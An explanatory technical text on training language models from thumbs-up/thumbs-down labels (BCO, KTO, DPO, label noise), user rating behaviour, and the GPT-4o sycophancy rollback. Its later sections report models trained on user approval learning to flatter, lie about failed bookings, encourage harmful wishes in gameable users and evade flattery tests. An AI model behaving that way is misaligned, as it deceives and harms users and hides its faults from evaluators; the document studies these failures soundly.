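The labels helped most when training used them from the beginning. On personal data, where lower is better, the score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with it only for the second half of the text, and 0.0023 with it only for the last tenth. None of the models was safe against an adversary. When another language model searched for prompts that provoked bad output, the scores were still rising after ten rounds.

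Ethayarajh and colleagues found that conditional training, used as a fine-tuning method, did no better than DPO at any model size. A group of methods that included DPO did significantly better from 13 billion parameters upward. One possible reason is that multiplying by p can separate good answers from mediocre ones only to a limited degree.

### The model as its own classifier

Jung and colleagues' method, *binary classifier optimization* (BCO), turns the language model into a classifier that predicts the label. A classifier of this type computes a number, the *logit*, and passes it through σ to get the probability of "good". In the basic version of BCO, the logit is β × ℓ, so the only way to predict "good" for an answer is to make that answer more likely than it was under the old model:

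after "good": loss = −log σ(βℓ)

after "bad": loss = −log σ(−βℓ)

The connection to Advise follows from the point where this loss is lowest. Take β = 1 and an answer that a share p of users would approve. With enough labels, the average loss is lowest when the classifier's output equals p, which means that the logit is log(p/(1−p)). The logit is also the log of π/π₀, so

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × p/(1−p)

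The new probability is proportional to the old one times the odds of "good". The product rule gives the same result with the single-optimum formula. The agent multiplies its reward policy by (C/(1−C))^Δ, the odds that an action is optimal given only that action's labels, and then rescales.

Suppose the old model has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Old probability | Users who approve | Imitating approved answers (× p) | Classifier, rescaled (× odds) |
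|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 20% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.30 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.20 | 90% | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Probabilities must add up to 1, but the products in the last column add up to 2.225 before rescaling. Rescaling subtracts log 2.225, or 0.80, from the log-ratio of every answer to this prompt, which the basic classifier can't account for. BCO corrects most of the problem by subtracting a *reward shift* δ from the logit. With δ = −0.80, the classifier in the example would fit exactly. But BCO uses the same δ for every prompt, and each prompt needs its own constant, so the formula holds only approximately.

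Jung and colleagues derived the method differently. They proved that the classifier's loss on a good and a bad answer is always larger than DPO's loss on the same pair, so reducing the classifier's loss limits DPO's loss without requiring paired answers. Suppose βℓ is 3 for the good answer and 1 for the bad one. DPO's loss is 0.13 and the classifier's is 1.36, mostly because the classifier predicts "good" for the bad answer. Subtracting a shift of 2, the midpoint of the two values, reduces the classifier's loss to 0.63. Jung and colleagues also proved that the midpoint is the best shift for a pair, and BCO uses the midpoint between the average values of all good and all bad examples.

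### Where the likeness to Advise ends

Advise becomes more certain as labels accumulate, while the classifier estimates the share of users who approve. If eight of ten labels on an answer are "good", the classifier gives odds of 4 to 1, as it would for 80 out of 100. Advise with C = 0.8 uses the difference between the eight good labels and the two bad ones, which is six, and gives odds of 4⁶, or about 4,100 to 1.

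In practice each answer has one label, and p is the share of approvals among answers that the network treats as similar. As with critiques of battles, the network may attribute approval to the wrong feature. If users approve correct answers that happen to be long, it may learn to write long answers.

The constant β restores some of the sharpness. The classifier fits best when the new probability is proportional to π₀ × odds^(1/β). Jung and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their 2024 experiments, which makes the exponent 10. Odds of 4 to 1 would then multiply an answer's probability by about a million, as a lead of ten labels would in Advise. So 1/β takes the place of the label difference, but the designer chooses it instead of counting labels. Training usually stops after one or a few passes through the data, long before the model reaches such extremes.

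The formulas omit C because the classifier's p already reflects the trainer's reliability. If users label good answers correctly with probability C, a fraction C of the labels on a good answer will be "good", and the classifier's odds will be C/(1−C), the same factor Advise uses for one "good" label. The designer doesn't have to guess C, but the classifier cannot distinguish careless users from careful users who disagree about an answer.

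The old model also differs from a reward policy, which comes from the agent's own experience of the task. A language model's probability for an answer mostly reflects how common such answers were in its training text, which is weaker evidence of quality. DPO's best fit also multiplies the old model's odds by the vote odds, raised to the power 1/β. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe how the new model can therefore still favor an answer that most annotators rejected. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the old model wrote B nine times as often. At β = 1, the votes multiply the odds for A by 1.5, and the new model still writes B six times as often as A. At β = 0.1, they multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the new model writes A about six times as often as B.

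### KTO

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), Ethayarajh and colleagues' method, takes its name from the psychologists behind *prospect theory*. That theory describes how people value an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, and how they feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. KTO applies this to answers:

after "good": loss = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(ℓ − z₀))]

after "bad": loss = λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − ℓ))]

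Here z₀ is the reference point, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable examples. Suppose both weights are 1, z₀ is 0 and β is 0.1, the recommended default. If training has raised ℓ to 10 for an answer, the loss is 0.27 if the answer is labeled "good" and 0.73 if it is labeled "bad". A log-ratio of 10 means that the answer is 22,000 times as likely as before, which for an answer of 200 tokens requires raising the probability of each token by about 5 percent.

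The reference point z₀ is the average log-ratio over answers the new model would write, and it measures how far the model has moved from the old one. Raising probabilities indiscriminately is pointless because z₀ rises too. Generating fresh answers to measure z₀ would be slow, so the researchers estimate it from the training batch. They pair each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero.

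Jung and colleagues think this floor at zero hinders training. They argue that the average log-ratio has to fall as the model learns. Both positions are reasonable because they average over different answers. If the old model gave two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61. Weighted by how often the old model wrote each answer, they average −0.51. Weighted by how often the new model writes them, they average 0.37. KTO's definition uses the second average, which is never negative, while BCO's shift can go below zero.

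KTO is further from Advise than BCO is, because it never computes odds. Its average push on an answer that a share p of users approve is proportional to

[λ_D p − λ_U (1 − p)] × σ(u) σ(−u), with u = β(ℓ − z₀)

The second factor is always positive, so with equal weights the direction depends only on whether more than half of the users approve. KTO raises both an answer that 60 percent like and one that 95 percent like, but it raises the first less than a quarter as fast. If trained indefinitely on a table of answers, it would keep going in that direction, much as Advise does when the designer sets C to 1. In practice, this movement is limited because training is short and u soon reaches values where the second factor is tiny.

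### How well single labels work

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into two labels, "good" for the chosen answer and "bad" for the rejected one. They call this assumption naive, since both answers may be good. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter model after one pass over the same data. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains a mix of difficult reasoning tasks.

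| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, only one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to thumbs ratings, because the model there was trained on only one answer per prompt and half as much data, and KTO still beat DPO. On two further tests, of general knowledge and programming, all these methods scored within about a point and a half of one another.

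In a second experiment, the researchers aligned Mistral-7B, an open model, on conversations written by volunteers. A language model judged its answers against the reference answers. Its answers won 60.0 percent of the time with DPO, 65.2 percent with KTO on all answers, and 63.1 percent with KTO on one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72 percent. Each figure had a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the last result shows that single labels were about as good as comparisons, but not that they were better.

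Jung and colleagues obtained a different ranking in the 2025 version of their paper. On two comparison datasets and four models, KTO generally did worse than DPO, and BCO did about as well as DPO. They also used a dataset of answers to real users' questions that people had rated for helpfulness, counting the top score, 4, as "good" and everything else as "bad". On this dataset, BCO beat DPO with all four models, and KTO beat DPO only with the small ones. DPO may have done worse because the better answer in some of its pairs was still mediocre.

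The results conflict most directly on whether the log helps. Using log σ makes KTO's loss close to BCO's and lowered KTO's GSM8K score by 11 points, yet Jung and colleagues credit the same log with part of BCO's advantage. The methods' different reference points could matter, as could the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually needs two to ten times DPO's learning rate, but Jung and colleagues used the same settings for all methods, so their comparison may understate KTO's performance. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), which adapts models to individual users, favors BCO's reference point because it introduces less bias.

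A more recent comparison gives mixed results. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three models with KTO on split pairs and measured how often their answers beat those of the same model trained with DPO. Averaged over seven test sets, KTO won 49 percent of the time with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 57 percent with a 2.7-billion one and 51 percent with a 7-billion one. On prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless replies, KTO lost to DPO with all three models. Single labels were still far better than no feedback, since the models beat their DPO-trained versions only 11 to 29 percent of the time before KTO training.

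*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to language models that don't generate text from left to right, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

### When one label is much more common

Users may click one thumb far more often than the other. If a service loses 90 percent of its "good" labels at random, the odds of "good" in the data fall tenfold for every answer. In principle this doesn't matter for the classifier, because a common factor drops out in the rescaling and the shift δ can absorb it. However, the service has lost information about what good answers look like.

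Label imbalance changes which answers KTO teaches a model to avoid. If both labels have equal weight but training uses only a tenth of the "good" ones, it favors an answer only if 0.1 × p exceeds 1 − p, where p is the share of users who like the answer. The model would learn to avoid every answer that fewer than 91 percent of users like. Raising λ_D, the weight on "good" labels, to 10 restores the threshold to 50 percent.

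Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that λ_D times the number of good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of bad ones. They tested the rule on a model with 7 billion parameters by randomly discarding up to 90 percent of the good examples, with λ_D set to 13.33 at 90 percent. KTO still beat DPO trained on the full data. The rule comes from experiments, and the results are sensitive to the weights. With balanced data, halving λ_D lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5, and doubling it lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 43.0. The researchers add that a designer who mainly wants to prevent harm, such as toxic output, may do better with more weight on the bad examples.

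The two labels may also come from different kinds of prompt. In the 2024 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues looked at scores for answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and counted only the top score as "good". Chat prompts had a balanced mix of labels, but prompts with factual questions had mostly "bad" ones. A classifier can then lower its loss by learning that factual questions go with "bad", but this doesn't help in choosing which answer to write.

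Their remedy gives each "bad" example a weight equal to the odds of "good" for that kind of prompt. If one kind has 10 "good" and 90 "bad" labels, each "bad" counts as one ninth, so the two labels carry equal total weight. A separate small classifier estimates the odds from the text of the prompt. The researchers trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters and measured how often its answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The model won 12.2 percent of the time with the plain classifier, 13.8 percent with the reward shift, 14.8 percent with the weights alone, and 16.2 percent with both. KTO did not improve the same model on two of the study's three datasets.

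### Wrong labels

Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5 and 20 percent, and *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) mentions rates above 20 percent in comparison data.

If a random share η of the labels is flipped, the share of "good" labels on an answer changes from p to p + (1 − 2p)η. *ROPO* (2024) proves the same formula for the preference probabilities that DPO learns. With η = 0.2, an answer that 90 percent of users like appears to have 74 percent approval, and its odds of a "good" label fall from 9 to 2.8. An answer that 10 percent like appears to have 26 percent approval. The ratio between the two answers' odds falls from 81 to about 8. Random flips weaken the preference a classifier learns without reversing it, just as a lower C weakens the effect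 of each label in Advise.

A designer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduces a corrected loss, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes as

[(1 − η) × loss(label as given) − η × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2η)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on the true labels. With η = 0.2, it is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss with the label reversed. The denominator equals 2C − 1, the rate at which the label difference grows in Advise, and it reaches zero when the labels are pure noise. The formula was made for comparisons, but the algebra is the same for thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. The formula also needs an equivalent of C. The 2024 paper assumes that the learner knows the flip rate, and its experiments choose a value by testing several on held-out data.

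When KTO weights approving and disapproving labels equally, random flips multiply the average push on an answer by 1 − 2η, which slows learning but never changes its direction. With unequal weights, flips can change the direction. At λ_D = 2 and λ_U = 1, KTO makes an answer more likely if more than a third of its labels are approving. If 20 percent of users like an answer and 30 percent of labels are flipped, 38 percent of its labels are approving, so KTO makes the answer more likely instead of less.

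KTO also nearly ignores labels that strongly contradict the model. Suppose an answer with u = −3 is labelled "good", although training has already made that answer much less likely. BCO gives the label a weight of 0.95, and KTO gives it 0.05. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider KTO's low weight a possible advantage because such a label may be a mistake, while Jung and colleagues consider it a flaw because the label may be right and the model wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that risk and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

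The tests with deliberately corrupted labels used comparisons or graded ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about thumbs. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a planning task on which a model beat a stronger Google model's answers 47.7 percent of the time before DPO training. After training, it won 83.0 percent of the time with 10 percent of the comparisons flipped, 81.5 percent with 20 percent flipped and 79.6 percent with 30 percent flipped, so most of the benefit remained.

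*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) covers a reward model trained on graded ratings of single answers, which are closer to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. The model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half of the ratings were random, but stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 when the ratings were systematically too high or too low. Accuracy held up best on safety judgments and worst on difficult chat and reasoning questions.

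Errors that follow a pattern are harder to average out than random ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticizes earlier work for assuming a fixed flip rate, and estimates a separate rate for each example from features of the text. In one test, *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flips comparisons according to length, so that shorter answers seem better. A network trained on such data would learn that people prefer short answers, and more data of the same kind would reinforce the error.

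Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, uses the model being trained to judge whether a comparison is labelled correctly, reversed or a tie. It measures how far the difference between the two log-ratios is from its recent average. If the result clearly supports the label, PLC-DPO trains on the label as given. If the result clearly contradicts the label, PLC-DPO mostly reverses it. In between, it discourages a strong preference either way. Averaged over 57 combinations of model, dataset and test, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for the next best method. Like Yamagata and colleagues' agent, PLC-DPO has little basis for judging labels at the start of training, so it begins with ordinary DPO and phases in the corrections later. If the model strongly favours the wrong response by then, PLC-DPO will reverse a correct label.

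## How well users' thumbs ratings measure quality

Advise allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people always label an action by whether it was the best one. A chat user who clicks thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, or only that it was pleasant to read. Most users never click, so the ratings come from a small group that may differ from the rest.

### Who rates, and how often

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of use of a coding assistant at Google. The 372 developers in their sample had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling about 36,000 turns. The developers rated about 200 of those turns (0.6 percent), or roughly one for every two developers. Yamagata and colleagues' method estimates each trainer's consistency separately, so it would have almost no data for each developer.

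Ratings this rare can mislead even when every click is honest. Suppose 90 percent of answers please the user, pleased users click thumbs-up 0.5 percent of the time, and displeased users click thumbs-down 1.5 percent of the time. Then 0.6 percent of answers get a rating, as at Google, but only 75 percent of the ratings are positive. This bias does no harm if it affects every answer equally, but it matters if some answers prompt more clicks than others. If flattery doubles the rate at which pleased users click, the odds that a flattering answer's rating is positive rise from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1, even though flattery pleases no more people.

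Silence carries almost no information at these rates. In the example, users stay silent after 99.5 percent of the answers that please them and 98.5 percent of those that don't, so one silence raises the odds of a pleasing answer by about 1 percent, and it takes 69 silences to double them.

People who do click choose thumbs-up far more often than thumbs-down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8 percent of the ratings were positive. The monthly share rose from 72.8 percent in December 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025. Better answers may explain the rise, but so may a change in who clicks. Software development made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations, and people have less reason to press thumbs-down when a model seldom fails at basic tasks.

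For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruited through social media, forums and a paid survey site. Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, though the association was weak. People who had used other AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Among 78 respondents who had never given feedback in the interface, about a third did not know they could. The survey can't be used to estimate how common rating is, because the researchers looked for people who had given feedback. Users also couldn't change a rating after sending it, so someone who found an error the next day could not take back a thumbs-up.

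### Verdicts in the next message

Researchers have tried to use a user's reaction in the next message as an *implicit label* for the last answer. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each developer's follow-up message. It found a positive or negative reaction in about 8 percent of turns, 13 times as many as had thumbs ratings. The model agreed with two human readers on 75 percent of a sample, and agreement was higher for negative messages (85 percent) than for positive ones (69 percent). Thumbs ratings and sentiment tended to agree in the 32 turns that had both a rating and a clear sentiment, but that is too few turns to say how closely.

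Unlike Claude's thumbs, these implicit labels are more often negative than positive. At Google, about 7 percent of turns were negative and 1 percent positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) found that users expressed dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447 of 148,715 longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. One likely reason is that a user has to complain to get a better answer but gains nothing by praising a good one.

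Another classifier, used in a study of ChatGPT, gave the opposite result. It labeled more than four times as many interactions good as bad, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Human labels can hardly settle which classifier is right, because people disagree about them too. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that human annotators in that study had a kappa of 0.13 on the quality of an interaction, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

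The user's next message helps a classifier detect satisfaction when it contains a clear reaction. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier that saw only the conversation and the chatbot's reply detected satisfaction with about 75 percent accuracy. Adding the user's next message raised this to about 95 percent. But people in that dataset had to write feedback after a bad reply. On chats where they did not have to, the classifier's score rose only from 65 to 71.

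Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training a model toward answers that users praised and away from answers they complained about can make the model worse. In one of their two datasets, the prompts behind praised answers were of lower quality than average, and many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it for complying. The feedback was also hard to find, and a language model that labeled every turn of a conversation caught only 36 percent of the feedback that human readers had marked.

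Liu and colleagues then tried using the content of users' complaints, not only the fact that they complained. They had a stronger model write new answers that took the complaints into account and trained on those answers. This improved performance on a test of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful and that the automatic judges miss its benefit. They had a model insert errors into good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, then asked other models to improve the answers with or without simulated user feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6 percent of the errors with feedback and 86.3 percent without it. The smaller one fixed 77.9 percent with feedback and 42.7 percent without it. On real user complaints, the larger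 model resolved 89 percent when it was shown the complaint and 70 percent when it wasn't.

The researchers also looked at the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. A strong language model comparing the two answers should always have preferred that one, but on the real complaints it did so in 34 percent of cases for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. The result with inserted errors is more reliable because the right answer is known. For real complaints, the test was whether the new answer did what the user wanted, which favors a model that had read the complaint. Human checks of that test had a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors.

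In the same study, only 47.9 percent of the real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question, so even sincere labels can mislead a learner. If a vegan user asks for a pasta recipe and rightly complains that it doesn't fit their diet, a learner that doesn't know the user is vegan would count the complaint against a recipe that is good for most other users.

One way to reduce such noise is to ignore most reactions. In *Learning through Discernment*, a model first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, treating thanks for the effort, sarcasm and hedging as unclear. Only clear verdicts get a score, so the method scores fewer reactions in exchange for accuracy.

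### Agreement with experts

Users who cannot check an answer may sincerely give it a rating that has little to do with its quality. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examines chatbot answers to questions from people whose abusers use technology against them, for instance by tracking a phone. Participants rated how confident they would feel following each answer's advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those they considered flawed. These were not thumbs ratings, and the study may have missed a small difference, but someone who feels confident about flawed advice will probably not press thumbs-down.

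Expert ratings are not always a reliable standard either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how well an answer soothed the user, 0.69 on how well it reframed the problem, and 0.40 on a third quality, called "Endorse". If a designer measured users' consistency against one expert's "Endorse" ratings, the result would also include noise from the expert's ratings.

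Ratings are probably more useful for factual errors that users notice. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on false statements, along with labeled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

### Which errors can a consistency value absorb?

Users can give a wrong rating because they press the wrong button by accident, cannot check the answer, like being agreed with, or want the model to misbehave. Advise represents all of these errors with one number, C, which works well only for accidental presses. Those are equally likely on every answer, so they cancel out as ratings accumulate.

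Users who cannot check an answer make errors in one direction. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, 30 percent of users can tell, and the rest press thumbs-up on anything that sounds right. A right answer then gets only positive ratings, and a wrong one gets 70 percent. Since 65 percent of all ratings are correct, a designer might set C to 0.65. If a wrong answer gets seven positive and three negative ratings, the label difference is 4, and the per-action formula gives odds of 12 to 1 that the answer is right. Dawid and Skene's model avoids this problem by using separate error rates for right and wrong answers. A thumbs-up then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.43, and a single thumbs-down shows that it is wrong, unless users sometimes reject right answers by mistake.

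Flattery is harder to handle because most raters may share the error. Suppose users judge 80 percent of questions well, with C = 0.9. On the other 20 percent, most users hold a mistaken belief and three quarters of the ratings favor the answer that agrees with it, so C is 0.25. The average C is 0.77. But a designer who has no correct answers to compare with, and who estimates C from how often users agree with one another, gets 0.87. The estimate is too high because users who are wrong three times in four agree with one another as often as users who are right three times in four.

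More ratings make this worse. After 100 ratings, the agreeable wrong answer leads by about 50, and at C = 0.87 Advise puts the odds in its favor above 10⁴⁰ to 1. A separate C for each kind of question would help, because a value of 0.25 reverses the labels. But the designer cannot estimate that value from the ratings alone and needs some verdicts from a source that does not share the belief.

A separate C for each user would also neutralize malicious raters, but one rating for every two users is too few to estimate it. A few malicious users can do more damage than their share suggests, because their ratings are concentrated on one kind of answer. For example, if only people who want instructions for a crime ask for them, those people supply nearly all the ratings on such answers.

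### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the update, starting three days later. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened its main reward signal, which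 had been holding flattery in check.

Neither account reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, so the ratings may have contributed much or little. OpenAI does say that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the shift.

The ratings also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI tests new versions on a small share of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were good, and the company gave them more weight than the concerns of some expert testers, who had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. A test based partly on users' approval could not detect a fault that users approved of, and OpenAI had no separate test for flattery at that stage.

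Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add such tests and block a release over behavior problems even if user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and change how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. OpenAI did not say in either account that it would stop using thumbs ratings.

### Models trained on simulated approval

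Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training on thumbs ratings for many rounds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, other language models rated the conversations, and the researchers used KTO to train the model on those with especially good or bad ratings.

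Simulated users gave ratings in four kinds of situation, with 128,000 different opening prompts in all. Their ratings rewarded bad behavior in each kind.

| Situation | Opening prompts | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 76,800 | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | 12,800 | Apparent success, since the user cannot see that the booking failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
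| Advice on a risky choice | 25,600 | A user who made the harmful choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | 12,800 | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree with even extreme views |

The model learned these behaviors within a few rounds, despite being safety-trained against them. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned them too.

In the therapy situation, the researchers made only 2 percent of users gameable, meaning that these users might approve of harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. It encouraged their harmful wishes and behaved properly with everyone else. If the other 98 percent always rate correctly, the users as a group have a C of 0.98, which looks excellent. But C is close to zero for prompts from gameable users, which are the prompts where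 the model misbehaves.

Standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely detected the change. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the scores were no different from those of the original model. Adding safety data to each round improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even at 75 percent of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking situation the model stopped lying and instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to notice.

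These users were programs, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of their ratings were unrealistic, especially in the advice situation. They did not test the method on real people, partly for ethical reasons. The experiment therefore shows what repeated training on bad ratings can do, but not how often people give such ratings.

Sharma and colleagues' data on Claude provide some evidence of how well thumbs ratings measure quality. They used a classifier to find conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgments that were not their own, or to actions they would not otherwise choose. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, but it was well below average when users showed signs of regret after acting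 on the AI's advice or adopting its moral judgments.

Users therefore seem to rate harmful conversations down when they notice the harm and up when they don't. Severe cases are rare. Even the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less agreeable reply.

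### What reading ratings as labels would have changed

OpenAI added users' approval to its training as another reward, with a weight that someone had to choose. Under the label reading, the designer would instead estimate C, how often a thumbs-up is right, and could do so by comparing a sample of ratings with expert verdicts. C might be below 0.5 for questions where users like to hear that they are right, which is a warning that a reward weight cannot give. However, the designer would have to think of checking those questions separately, and OpenAI's release tests did not check specifically for flattery.

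Treating ratings as labels also removes the model's incentive to seek approval later in the conversation. In the advice situation, the model gained by pushing the user toward a choice that improved the mood and the ratings that followed. If each rating counts only for the answer being rated, the model gets no credit for the effect of that push on later ratings. But this would not have helped in the therapy and politics situations, where the model gave a single answer and the user rated it directly. According to OpenAI's description of its training, the reward signals rate one response at a time, so later approval may not have been rewarded anyway.

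Using a fixed set of ratings once limits how much the model can change. Suppose the old model flatters in 10 percent of its answers and is honest in the rest, and users approve of 80 percent of the flattering answers and 60 percent of the honest ones. A model trained to imitate the approved answers flatters 13 percent of the time. Training with a classifier method like BCO, with β = 1, raises this to 23 percent. But if the company repeatedly releases the BCO-trained model, collects new ratings and trains again, the share grows to 44 percent in the second round, 68 percent in the third and 94 percent in the fifth.

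Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate because training repeated in the same way over successive rounds. Limiting training to one round offers little protection if β is small and training runs long, since at β = 0.1 the best fit multiplies the odds of flattery by about 18,000.

Limiting how far the ratings can shift the model doesn't change the direction of the shift, since users still prefer the flattering answer. A second source of evidence can change the direction if its errors differ from the users'. Suppose experts' verdicts favor the honest answer by 4 to 1. The ratings in the example favor the flattering answer by 2.67 to 1, so the product of the two favors the honest answer by 1.5 to 1. The model's share of flattering answers then falls from 10 to 7 percent. If the designer counts the ratings twice, the product favors the flattering answer by 1.8 to 1, and the share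 rises to 16 percent.
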